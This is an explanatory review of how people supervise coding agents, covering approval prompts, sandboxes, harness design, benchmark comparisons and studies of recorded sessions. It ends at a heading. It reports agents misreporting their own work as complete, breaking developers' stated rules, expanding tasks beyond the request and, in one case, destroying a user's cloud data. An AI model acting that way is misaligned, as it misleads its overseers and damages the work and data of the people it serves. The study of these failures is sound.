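# Human supervision of coding agents: what people still do and which of it tools can take over

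## Coding agents and the people who supervise them

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by calling tools. It reads and edits files, runs commands and acts on the results. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are widely used examples. Earlier AI assistants mostly suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed, whereas an agent takes a request in ordinary language, such as "fix the failing tests", and works through the whole job. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 31% of developers reported using agents. In a smaller follow-up survey in April 2026, the figure was 59%, as Wu, Wermke and colleagues note in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026).

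People still do much of the work when they use a coding agent. They explain what they want, tell the agent where to look, stop it when it goes wrong, allow or refuse dangerous commands and read its output. An intervention is any such action a person takes during a session (one continuous piece of work with an agent) to help, correct, stop or approve the agent.

### Repositories, tests and pull requests

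Programmers keep a project's files in a repository, a shared folder that also holds the history of every change. GitHub, a website that hosts repositories, defines a branch as a parallel version of the repository. To change something, a programmer works on a branch, so that the main version stays as it is, and then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to the main version. Colleagues read the diff, which shows what the change adds and removes, and then ask for corrections or merge the change into the main version.

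A test is a small program that runs one piece of the software and compares the result with the expected one. Tests mainly guard against regressions, in which a change breaks something that used to work. A linter checks the code for forbidden patterns without running it. Many teams have a server run their tests whenever someone saves a change to the repository, a practice called continuous integration. These checks catch many mistakes, but a test covers only the case its writer thought of, and software can pass every test and still do the wrong thing.

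### The agent loop

The core of a coding agent is a short loop. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents a working agent called Ark to show how the parts fit together, and Ark's central loop takes 18 lines of code. On each pass, the program sends the model the task and a record of what has been done so far. The model replies with one request: list the files in a folder, read a file, search for some text, run the tests, or finish. The program carries out the request, adds the output to the record and starts the next pass. The loop stops when the model asks to finish or the number of passes reaches a limit.

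Commercial agents run the same cycle with more tools. In Codex, as Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), the model either requests a tool call or writes a message to the user, and that message hands control back. One user message and everything the agent does in response make up a turn, which can include hundreds of tool calls. (Anthropic's developer documentation uses "turn" for a single pass through the loop.)

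The model retains nothing between requests, so the program has to resend the record each time. Everything the model receives with a request is its context, which has a maximum length. When a long session approaches that limit, Claude Code replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns in *How Claude Code works* that detailed instructions from early in the session can be lost this way. Developers therefore put lasting instructions in a context file, which is kept in the repository and often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md.

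According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop ordinarily ends when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. So "done" means that the model has stopped calling tools and written that it is finished. It may have run the tests first, and usually should have, but the basic loop doesn't require it to.

The harness is everything around the model that lets it work as an agent: tools, instructions, memory, checks, permissions and logs. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) studied the source code of eleven harnesses. They start from the formula "agent equals model plus harness", which a series of articles from the software company LangChain had made popular earlier that year. The smallest of the eleven has about 100 lines of code. The large commercial ones have permission systems, error recovery, memory that lasts across sessions and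 the means to run several agents together. A team that uses a commercial agent generally cannot change the model, but it can change much of the harness, for example by adding a test or a rule about which commands may run. Most attempts to replace a human supervisor with a tool are changes of this kind.

### One bug fix, with a person at every step

People who supervise coding agents commonly state the goal, point to context, choose tools, interpret failures, enforce design rules, approve risky commands, check the result and clean up. Each of these eight jobs is a runtime function, meaning that a person or a tool must do it while the agent works.

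A small online shop promises free shipping on orders of €50 or more, but it charged a customer €4.90 for shipping on an order of exactly €50. A developer at the shop *states the goal* by telling the agent that orders of exactly €50 should ship free. The goal is incomplete because the developer hasn't said whether an order still ships free if a coupon reduces it from €55 to €50. That depends on the shop's policy, and if nobody tells the agent what the policy is, it will guess.

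The agent searches the repository for "shipping" and finds two functions that calculate the fee, one used by the live shop and one used only to reprint old invoices. It opens the one for invoices. The developer *points to context* by naming the right file. She also *chooses tools*. The full set of tests takes forty minutes, so she tells the agent to run only the checkout tests, and she gives it a browser to load the basket page.

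The agent changes "more than 50" to "50 or more" and runs the tests. One fails with a message about a lost database connection. The agent treats its edit as the cause and starts to rewrite the connection code. The developer *interprets the failure* and finds that the test database on her machine has stopped, which has nothing to do with the edit.

The basket page also shows its own shipping estimate, which is still wrong. The agent corrects the estimate by making the page read the fee directly from the database. But the shop's programmers have a rule that pages must get prices from the pricing module and never access the database directly, because otherwise any change to the database could break every page. This kind of rule, about which parts of a program may depend on which others, is called an architectural boundary. Here the developer *enforces a design rule*, and the agent redoes the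 edit.

The test database is still causing problems, so the agent proposes a command that deletes and rebuilds it. Before she *approves the risky command*, the developer checks which database the settings point to, because running it on the live database would erase the customers' orders.

All the tests pass and the agent reports that it has fixed the bug. The developer *checks the result* by putting €50 of goods in a basket, and then €55 with a coupon. The shop has no test for the coupon case. Last, she *cleans up* by deleting an unused copy of the fee function and a script that prints shipping fees, both of which the agent left behind. Leftovers that the task did not need, such as duplicate code, debug scripts, stale documents and weakened tests, are called residue. She then opens a pull request.

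Real fixes of this size often go more smoothly than the shop example, which combines problems that more often occur separately. In Anthropic's *Agent loop*, an agent completes a similar repair in four passes without human intervention. It runs the tests, then reads two files, then edits one and reruns the tests, and finally reports back.

Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers who use agents why they step in. The most common reason, chosen by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction. Others were a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) and changes beyond the request (51%). Only about a third chose a risky or destructive command (34%) or files that the agent should not touch (35%). These are shares of developers, not incidents, so a reason that many chose may still come up rarely for each of them. Even so, the pattern suggests that people step in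 more to keep the agent on the intended task than to prevent disasters. One proposal treats every such intervention as a sign that a tool is missing.

### Approval, interruption and review

A person can supervise an agent before it acts, while it works, or after it has finished. The same person often does all three within an hour, but supervision at each stage catches different problems.

Before an agent acts, a person supervises it mostly by approving or refusing the action. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before every file edit and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system). Looser modes allow file edits without asking, or leave the decision to a classifier, a program that sorts risky actions from harmless ones. If the person refuses, the model receives a rejection message instead of the tool's output, and typically tries another approach or reports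 that it cannot proceed.

Frequent questions wear people down, and the usual remedy is a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files, commands and network addresses an agent can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes the sandbox, which sets technical limits, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask before crossing them. Codex can edit files and run routine commands within those limits without asking. Some builders add more safeguards. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes an agent with five independent safety layers, ranging from written instructions for the model to the user's own scripts, which can block an action before it runs. The paper argues that no single mechanism is enough for a program that can run any command.

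Actions need approval beforehand because some cannot be undone. Claude Code copies each file before editing it so that a user can restore it, but it cannot do the same for a remote database or a new software version already released to customers. Wu and colleagues point out that an action may also leave no trace in the code. For example, an agent can expose passwords by reading the file that contains them, and the diff will not show it. Reviewing code carefully is therefore no substitute for approving actions carefully, and developers who do the first don't seem more likely to do the second. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference well within the range of chance.

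People also do preparatory work, beyond approving what an agent does. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, in July and August 2025. Some listed things the agent must never delete. Others drafted plans with the agent or split a large task into pieces small enough to test one by one.

People can supervise a coding agent while it works by interrupting it. A Claude Code user can press the escape key to halt everything, or type a correction that the model reads once the running tool calls finish. It is less clear how much people watch. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely did, and they skimmed the agent's stated reasoning when they looked at it. One found that an agent that had gone wrong did not recover when corrected, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the request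 and start again. Yet 57% of the people Wu and colleagues surveyed a year later said they watched the output and intervened when needed. Task size may explain part of the difference, since the interviewed developers mostly gave agents small, quick jobs. Survey respondents may also have overstated how much they watch, because "I watch and step in when needed" is an easy answer to choose.

For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers working on tasks from their own projects, for about 40 minutes each, and then had them draw their way of working as a diagram. The researchers started from an older scheme for how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots, and had to add a stage called "Wait", in which developers left the agent running and planned the next task, supervised another agent or watched YouTube. Some checked on the agent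 now and then and stopped it if something seemed badly wrong.

After the agent finishes, the developer reviews its work by reading the diff, running tests and trying out the feature. The people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed discussed review more than any other part of the job. It was hard because they had not written the code, so even changing a font size could mean a long search for the right place. They also had to start the review again after each correction, because an agent asked to fix one thing might change others. Some took shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which would have missed the coupon in the shop example.

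### Capable agents and scarce attention

By late 2026 an agent can carry a task from request to tested change on its own and write most of a small program. Valente had Codex write almost all of Ark, 1,471 lines, and reviewed all of it. Of the project's 150 saved changes, 55 reorganised existing code and 48 dealt with documentation, while only about 13% added features.

Longer runs happen too. Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026, in which one developer described agents that ran "for days without interruption" after thorough planning and produced clean code. This is one person's account on a forum for enthusiasts, so it is weak evidence of how often such runs succeed, but it does show what developers now attempt. Another advantage developers mentioned was free time to manage other agents.

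Several agents working at once can write code faster than one person can read it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. About half found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible, and 41% often had agents report that work was finished when parts were missing or broken. Although 83% said that agents had reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. Understanding and reviewing agents' code ranked highest. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn and a paid survey platform and kept only 203 of 583 submissions after screening, so the percentages are a rough guide to developers at large.

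In the threads that Park and colleagues read, developers responded by moving the effort elsewhere. They planned more thoroughly, had one agent review another's code, and turned repeated corrections into permanent checks. One developer, tired of writing the same review comments, built a linter that looks for the problem automatically. Others may review less closely. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often, and found no sign that they compensated with extra safeguards.

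## A proposal to treat human help as a missing tool

One developer in those Reddit threads replaced a repeated review comment with a linter. Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness Engineering*, make this a general method. They argue that people stay involved with coding agents mainly because they provide support that the harness lacks. If a person has to tell the agent which file to open, for example, the harness lacks a tool for finding that file, and someone should build it.

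Zhong and Zhu argue that an agent's success or failure depends partly on what the model could see, which commands it could run and what feedback it got when something broke, yet observers credit or blame the model. They don't deny that the usual explanation, that models are not yet good enough at software work, also matters. Human programmers learn much of what they need to know from colleagues and experience. Someone who has worked at the online shop for a year knows which of the two shipping functions is live and that the test database sometimes stops. An agent knows these things only if somebody has written them down where it will read them. Otherwise, the agent guesses or a person steps in.

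### Eleven components and one rate

Zhong and Zhu list eleven harness components and match several kinds of human help to missing ones. When a person names the file to inspect, the harness lacks an adequate context manager. When a person explains a test failure, the harness lacks observability (logs and error output that the agent can use) or failure attribution, a step in which the agent works out the cause before it edits again. A person who checks the final behaviour stands in for a verification protocol, and one who deletes leftovers stands in for an "entropy auditor", where entropy means the mess that builds up in a codebase.

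| Component | Its job | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task interface | State the objective, the requirements and what counts as success | The agent works on the wrong thing |
| Context manager | Select and show the relevant parts of the project | The agent inspects the wrong files or misses a constraint |
| Tool registry | List the available tools and permitted commands | Commands fail, do damage or repeatedly time out |
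| Project memory | Keep notes on architecture, testing and known failures | The agent rediscovers the same facts or fixes the wrong layer |
| Task state | Track the current hypothesis, files inspected and next steps | The agent drifts or repeats work |
| Observability layer | Show logs, outputs and errors | Nobody can diagnose a failure or confirm a success |
| Failure attribution | Separate what happened, what should have happened and why | The agent tries random patches |
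| Verification protocol | Tie each requirement to a repeatable check | The agent reports success without proof |
| Permission boundary | Restrict risky actions and ask for approval | The agent makes unsafe changes |
| Entropy auditor | Detect residue | Stale documents and unneeded dependencies pile up |
| Intervention logger | Record human help and whether it was avoidable | The help goes unnoticed |

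The intervention logger is the odd one out, since it gives the agent nothing. Zhong and Zhu include it because they want to use human help as a measurement. Tests of agents normally forbid help or treat it as noise. They would record each instance along with the gap it filled, and then compute a "missing-harness human intervention rate":

rate = interventions that made up for a missing component ÷ episodes

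An episode is one attempt at one task. Suppose a developer gives an agent ten tasks and steps in twelve times, each time to do something that a component could have done. The rate is 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2 interventions per task. It is not a percentage and has no upper limit, because a person can step in many times during one task.

The rate is easy to misread. Twelve interventions on one task and none on the other nine also give 1.2. Naming a file counts as much as spending an hour on a database fault, although the log does record how burdensome each intervention was. The rate also falls to zero if the developer leaves the agent to fail without help. It means little without the other measures Zhong and Zhu list, such as the share of tasks that the agent completes and verifies unaided.

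### The login experiment

Zhong and Zhu propose giving the same model the same task at four levels of support, to separate the harness's contribution from the model's. At H0, the agent gets only the task description and the repository. H1 adds a list of tools and test commands, with instructions for using them. H2 adds notes on the project's architecture, testing and known failures, a file in which the agent tracks its progress, and guidance on choosing context. H3 adds a list of ready-made checks and written procedures for reproducing a bug, diagnosing it, verifying the fix and reporting the evidence.

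They tried the four levels on a small login application that they had built with a bug in it. A user who leaves the password empty should see "Password is required." Instead, the validation code let the empty password through, the next stage tried to match it to an account, and the user saw "Invalid credentials." Three checks test the repair:

- An empty password must produce the new message.
- The correct password must still work.
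- A wrong password must still produce "Invalid credentials."

The agent also had to add a test for the empty password and keep the existing tests passing or record that they were unstable.

At H3 the agent worked in five steps. It *reproduced* the bug by running the empty-password check and seeing the wrong message. It *attributed* the failure to the validation code. It *fixed* that code to reject passwords that are empty or contain only spaces, and added a test. It *verified* the result with the three checks and the login tests, and it *reported* the evidence for each requirement. The order matters because an agent that edits first may patch the message on the login page and leave the validation code wrong.

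The agent fixed the bug at every level, including H0. The levels differed in the records they produced.

| Level | Zhong and Zhu's label | Full test suite | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| H0 | Verified | Passed | The patch and the evaluators' own checks |
| H1 | Unverified | Timed out | The patch, a log of tool use, results of the login tests and linter |
| H2 | Unverified | Timed out | As H1, plus the project notes that the agent consulted and its progress file |
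| H3 | Verified | Timed out | As H2, plus the reproduced bug, the diagnosis, a check for each requirement and a report |

This is weak evidence for the proposal. Zhong and Zhu say they chose a small task to make the method easy to inspect, and they do not offer it as a comparison of performance. They ran each level once and do not name the model.

The label for H0 also seems to conflict with the paper's own rules. A fix that passes the three checks counts as verified if it comes with a verification protocol linking requirements to evidence, and as unverified if it doesn't. H0 has no such protocol by design. Perhaps H0 got its label because the full test suite passed only there, but the rules don't include that criterion. Relabelling H0 would make the results tidier but no more informative, because only H3 includes the protocol that the "verified" label requires.

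H3 had another advantage because its three ready-made checks were the same ones the evaluators used to grade every run, so the agent could see how it would be graded. In ordinary work, somebody has to write those checks first, and deciding what they should cover is a large part of checking the result. The shop, for example, had no test for an order with a coupon because nobody had thought of one.

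The experiment also cannot show that a harness saves human work. Zhong and Zhu report no intervention rate for any level, and they labeled none of the four runs as a fix that needed a person's help. If the agent needed no help at H0, there was none for H3 to remove. The better records might still help a reviewer who did not write the code, but Zhong and Zhu did not measure reviewing time.

It is also unclear how much of a harness the upper levels add, because nearly all of what they add is text for the agent to read. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) requires a loop, tools, context management, and at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys it. A program that rejects "done" until the checks pass would be such a control, but a written instruction to verify before finishing is not, because the agent can skip it.

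### Is the shortfall in the model or the harness?

Zhong and Zhu's wider claim is hard to test by their own criteria. They attribute a failure to the model only if the harness and the environment were adequate, but they do not say how to judge adequacy, and one can nearly always imagine another tool that would have helped.

The rival view is that better models need less scaffolding. If the next model can find the right file and understand its own error messages, a tool that does these things for today's model will soon be useless and may get in the way. For example, Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic's engineers added context resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this in the same harness, and the resets had become "dead weight". Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026)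 accordingly treats deciding what to remove as part of the work. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) also points out that developers increasingly train planning, tool use and verification into the models themselves.

The best experimental support comes from *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, for which Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness with removable parts and ran models of different sizes in it. One of their tests was SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues. A planning tool, which keeps a written plan in front of the model, raised a 30-billion-parameter model's success rate from 13.6% to 25.2%. A related 550-billion-parameter model did slightly better without the tool, at 67.8% against 65.8%, though planning made its runs cheaper. Similarly, the small model needed purpose-built tools for reading,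 searching and editing files, while the large one did better with only a command line, at 69.4% against 65.8%, and at less than half the cost.

Strength is only part of the explanation. Mistral-Medium-3.5, a model from another company, solved 68.6% of the tasks with the purpose-built tools, more than the 550-billion-parameter model did, but only 45.4% with just a command line. On a second benchmark, made up of command-line tasks, it did better without the extra tools.

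Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite side in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, arguing that for leading models of similar ability on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the model. They ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The barest harness could not retry a failed tool call or compress a long record, while the fullest also checked the agent's work at each step and could roll it back. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, compared with 2.5 to 5 points for changing the model. They reject the objection that better models will remove the problem, arguing that harnesses have grown more complex as models have improved and that no model can correct an error that the harness never shows it.

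The second half of that reply is stronger than the first. Harnesses may be growing for reasons unrelated to solving tasks. Barbaste and colleagues note that mini-SWE-agent, the 100-line harness in their study, has reported benchmark scores in the same range as those of far larger systems, although each system's developers measured their own results, with different models. They say the large systems add safety, recovery, cost management and room for extensions.

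*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares the effect of switching harness with the effect of rerunning the same one. Most of these comparisons lack that control, which matters because an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next with nothing changed. The study ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source product. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning the old harness. Switching model changed 26%. Across four models on a much larger set of tasks, Claude Code and the 100-line mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points. Removing Claude Code's file-editing tools, or its command line, left Claude Opus 5 within one task of its usual score on the 45 hardest tasks.

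Other comparisons of whole harnesses support the same conclusion. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) used 80 private tasks to reduce the risk that the models had seen the answers in training. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in a neutral one, and GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in the neutral one. With so few tasks, the study could have missed a real difference of several points. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) found differences of 0 to 8 points between three harnesses, but up to a fortyfold difference in how much text the model processed per solved task.

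Study design partly explains the conflict with Zhang and colleagues. They chose models with nearly equal scores and harnesses that differed widely, which makes a large harness effect more likely. They also stopped each run after 50 steps. On Liu and Han's hardest tasks, one model took 104 steps in Claude Code and 141 in mini-SWE-agent, so a limit of 50 may penalise any harness that wastes steps.

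Harnesses seem to matter more when a resource is scarce. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to a context of 20,480 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Shortening old tool results and responding when the agent got stuck raised complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a large context, the results were close on two of three benchmarks. Scarcity affected strong models too. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, the 550-billion-parameter model with a 32,000-token context solved 6.4% of tasks when the context was not managed, and over 50% with any of four ways of managing it.

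A model can also do much worse in one harness than in another. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 63 hard command-line tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in the OpenHands harness but 19 in PI, while GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI. They scored only one run of each pairing, so small differences mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop from 36 to 19.

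Their records of individual runs help explain why fit varies. In a sample of paired runs, the models began 180 of 192 responses to failures without a prompt from the harness. The harness mattered because it determined whether the model learned of the failure. PI sets no time limit on commands by default, and 34 runs hung on a command that never finished and sent nothing back. GPT-6 Astra mostly set its own time limits in PI. So either the model or the harness can do a job such as setting time limits, and a tool that one model needs may not help another.

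This is good evidence for part of Zhong and Zhu's list, especially usable feedback after a failure and management of context, but poor evidence that every agent needs a fixed set of eleven components. None of these experiments measured human help either. In benchmark tasks, a person has already written the goal and chosen the hidden tests that check the result. An agent that scores 95% on such tasks may still need a person to set the goal and decide how to check the result in other work.

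Some parts of a harness may even become more important as models improve. In Anthropic's managed service, the code that Claude writes runs in a sandbox where it cannot reach access credentials. Anthropic considered giving the agent credentials with limited permissions instead, but its engineers preferred complete separation because limited permissions depend on an assumption about what Claude cannot do with them, and Claude keeps getting smarter.

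### Wishes and consent

Zhong and Zhu's proposal fits best when the person gives the agent information it could have found itself. But if the online shop has no policy on coupons, and the developer tells the agent that an order still ships free when a coupon takes it below €50, she is making a decision that no context manager could have found beforehand. When she lets the agent delete the test database, she is giving consent. A tool can confirm that the settings point to the test database, but she must still decide whether she is willing to lose the data in it.

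Even *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey that puts code at the centre of agent systems, does not count human intent as code. It counts programs, tests, configuration files and logs, and it states that code used as a harness does not replace human goals.

Zhong and Zhu leave some room for this. Their permission boundary includes points at which a person must approve an action, their log has a label for avoidable help, and their rate counts only interventions that made up for a missing component. But they give no rule for deciding which interventions those are, and the rate depends on that decision. If five of the twelve interventions in the earlier example were decisions or approvals, the rate is 0.7 instead of 1.2. Even the most common reason in the survey by Wu and colleagues, that the agent misunderstood the task or went the wrong way, is hard to classify. The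 harness may have lost an instruction, the model may have misread it, or the developer may not yet have decided what she wanted.

One workable rule is to ask whether the answer existed before the person gave it. For example, a developer might tell an agent the coupon policy. Her help made up for a missing tool if the policy was in a document that the agent never opened, but not if she decided it on the spot. Once she has decided, she can add the policy to the project's notes, so a person may need to make many of these decisions only once. If a colleague has to explain the policy to an agent again next month, that help does make up for a missing tool.

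Consent is harder to store, because permission to delete the test database on Monday may not apply on Friday, when the database could hold a colleague's work. A team can give standing permission for a whole class of actions, but someone still has to choose the class and take responsibility for that choice. A team that counted approvals as missing tools could also lower its rate by switching off the approval prompts. To sort interventions properly, researchers need records of what people tell their agents, which the login experiment could not provide.

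## What people do in recorded coding sessions

Researchers can now study many recorded coding sessions, because some developers publish theirs and Anthropic analyses those of its users. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories, and other teams have already built benchmarks from them. The developers had installed an open-source tool from Entire.io that saves each session with the resulting code, so the researchers could see which lines of a commit (a saved set of changes) came from the agent and which from the person. The September 2026 version contains 229,000 user messages. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and 16% came from Entire.io's own repository.

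Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for breakdowns between developers and agents in 20,574 sessions. Of these, 5,785 came from an early version of SWE-chat, so the two datasets overlap. The rest were chat histories that developers published with a tool called SpecStory, mostly of sessions with an agent inside a code editor. GPT-5.4 read each session and listed the points at which the developer corrected the agent or complained. A second pass removed nearly half of the 29,896 candidates because the conversation did not support them, leaving 16,118 breakdowns. Two researchers checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

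Both collections come from early adopters who chose to work in public, so they contain no private company code. SWE-chat also misses any session where the developer gave up and committed nothing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) avoids these gaps by drawing on all interactive use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. But it covers only one company's agent, and Claude classified the sessions because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them.

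### How often people step in

Baumann and colleagues define pushback as a message that corrects or rejects the agent's work or reports that it failed. In Claude Code sessions, 45.7% of user messages were pushback. Users also interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, so they objected after a turn about ten times as often as they interrupted one. Neither rate changed much between January and September, and pushback was about as common when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when it wrote none.

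The researchers count a change of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", as a correction, even though the agent did what the user had asked, so it doesn't follow that agents get every second request wrong. A small language model labelled the messages. It agreed with two researchers about whether a message was pushback on 79 of the 100 messages they had also labelled.

Tang and colleagues used some of the same sessions but got much lower numbers. They found about 5 breakdowns per 100 user messages when people ran the agent from a command line, and 13 per 100 when they used it inside an editor. They counted each breakdown once, even if the developer complained about it several times, and left out doubtful cases. Depending on what researchers count, people correct coding agents in somewhere between one message in twenty and almost one in two.

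Supervision also changes with practice. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic explains that people stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. This is plausible, because people who approve every command can refuse one they object to and rarely need to interrupt. But experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. And since Claude Code asks for approval by default, some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people who always wanted it and eventually changed the setting.

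Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same period, the success rate on their hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled.

### Code that people discard

People can also reject an agent's work without saying anything, by not keeping its code. In SWE-chat, 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote ended up in a commit. The largest loss, about 30%, was code that people deleted or left out. The researchers checked 100 such deletions, and 92 never reappeared in any form. The true share of surviving code is probably lower than 59%, because abandoned sessions are missing from the data.

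The share was only 44.3% in April 2026, when *SWE-chat* first appeared with 6,000 sessions. Agents may have improved since then, but the sample also changed. The number of repositories more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, a style that Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding. People kept 65% of the agent's lines in those sessions, compared with 56% when they wrote part of the code themselves. They may have kept more because the code was better or because they checked less of it, so keeping a higher share is not always a good sign.

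The security results make the second explanation more worrying. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for insecure patterns, on the files before and after each commit:

| Who wrote the committed code | New security findings per 1,000 lines | Findings fixed per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| The person wrote all of it | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| The person and the agent both wrote some | 0.15 | 0.08 |
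| The agent wrote more than 99% | 0.47 | 0.08 |

These are automatic warnings, and nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit the problems they flag. A third of the warnings came from one rule about GitHub automation scripts. The rule warns when a project refers to a script by a label that the script's owner can later point at different code.

The size of the human-only commits may also weaken the comparison between people and agents. The rate for all commits together is 0.13, barely above the rate for people alone, so vibe-coded commits can contain only a few percent of all the lines counted, and the human-only commits must be very large. If they include imported libraries or machine-generated files, their low rate is poor evidence that people write safer code.

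### Who makes the decisions

Counting corrections misses the decisions people make before anything goes wrong. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, classify each as planning or execution, and credit it to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run).

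In the shop example, the rule that an order of exactly €50 ships free is a planning decision. When the developer tells the agent which of two files to edit, she makes an execution decision. Much of the help Zhong and Zhu want tools to provide is with execution, and users already make relatively few of those decisions.

Claude typically took about 10 actions per user message. It took about 8 when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

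The model also rated how well each user seemed to know the subject of the task. A novice's message set off about 5 actions and an expert's about 12. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Knowing how to program mattered less. People in software jobs had this kind of success in about 30% of their sessions, compared with about 26% for people in other jobs.

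Anthropic compared sessions of similar kind and value, which rules out some other explanations for the gap between novices and experts. But the expertise rating is partly circular, because it depends on what users ask Claude to verify and on whether they correct Claude more often than Claude corrects them. A user may be rated a novice just because the session went badly.

### What goes wrong before a correction

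Tang and colleagues sorted the breakdowns in their study into seven kinds. The shares add up to more than 100% because a breakdown can fit more than one kind.

| What the agent did | All breakdowns | In an editor | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule that the developer had stated | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
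| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran a malformed command or tool call | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Faulty code is only the fourth most common kind of problem. In many of the other cases, the agent could program well enough but did the wrong thing or described its work incorrectly. One developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, and the agent changed the format. The developer had wanted an explanation and meant the slides to stay in landscape. Another developer asked an agent to confirm that a task was complete and working. The agent reported that all ten parts were in place, but the developer's next attempt to use the feature failed because a database column was missing.

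The labels for causes are less reliable. The model agreed with the researchers' final labels in 72% of test cases, and the two researchers had agreed with each other in only 65%. The most common cause, at 36.5% of breakdowns, was that the agent didn't follow an instruction it had clearly received. Vague or inconsistent instructions accounted for 15.4%, acting before gathering enough information for 11.1%, and expanding the task for 9.5%. Losing track of something said earlier accounted for 4.3%, and following a default habit against the developer's wishes for 2.4%. In 26.9% of breakdowns, the log did not show a cause.

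In 90.5% of breakdowns, the only harm was extra effort and lost trust, while 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven breakdowns, or 0.07%, did damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, an agent's changes to a cloud service destroyed existing user data, and its next proposed changes would have deleted the user accounts again. The exact shares are uncertain because the model's severity labels matched the researchers' in only 64% of test cases. When the researchers reran 500 sessions with a different model, serious damage stayed below 2%, a much looser limit than 0.07%.

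This fits the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which developers stepped in more often to redirect an agent than to stop a dangerous command. Tang and colleagues warn against treating the low damage as proof that agents are safe, because developers were there to catch mistakes. On the command line, where people give agents broader jobs, 7.8% of damaging breakdowns affected something outside the project, such as a live service, compared with 1.6% in editors.

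Breakdowns per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Agents probably improved, but command-line sessions, which have fewer breakdowns per message, also became more common in the data. That shift alone would lower the overall rate, and Tang and colleagues do not report the trend separately for the two settings.

The trends differed by kind of breakdown. Broken rules made up a growing share of breakdowns in both settings. Misreported work also grew as a share overall, but the rise was not statistically significant in either setting alone. The shares of faulty code and wrong diagnoses shrank. Because the total was falling, agents did not necessarily break more rules per message than before.

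Tang and colleagues suggest that developers reward models more for writing code that passes tests, which is easy to measure, than for following instructions or reporting honestly. That would explain the pattern, but the logs aren't enough to test it.

### Errors that agents correct themselves

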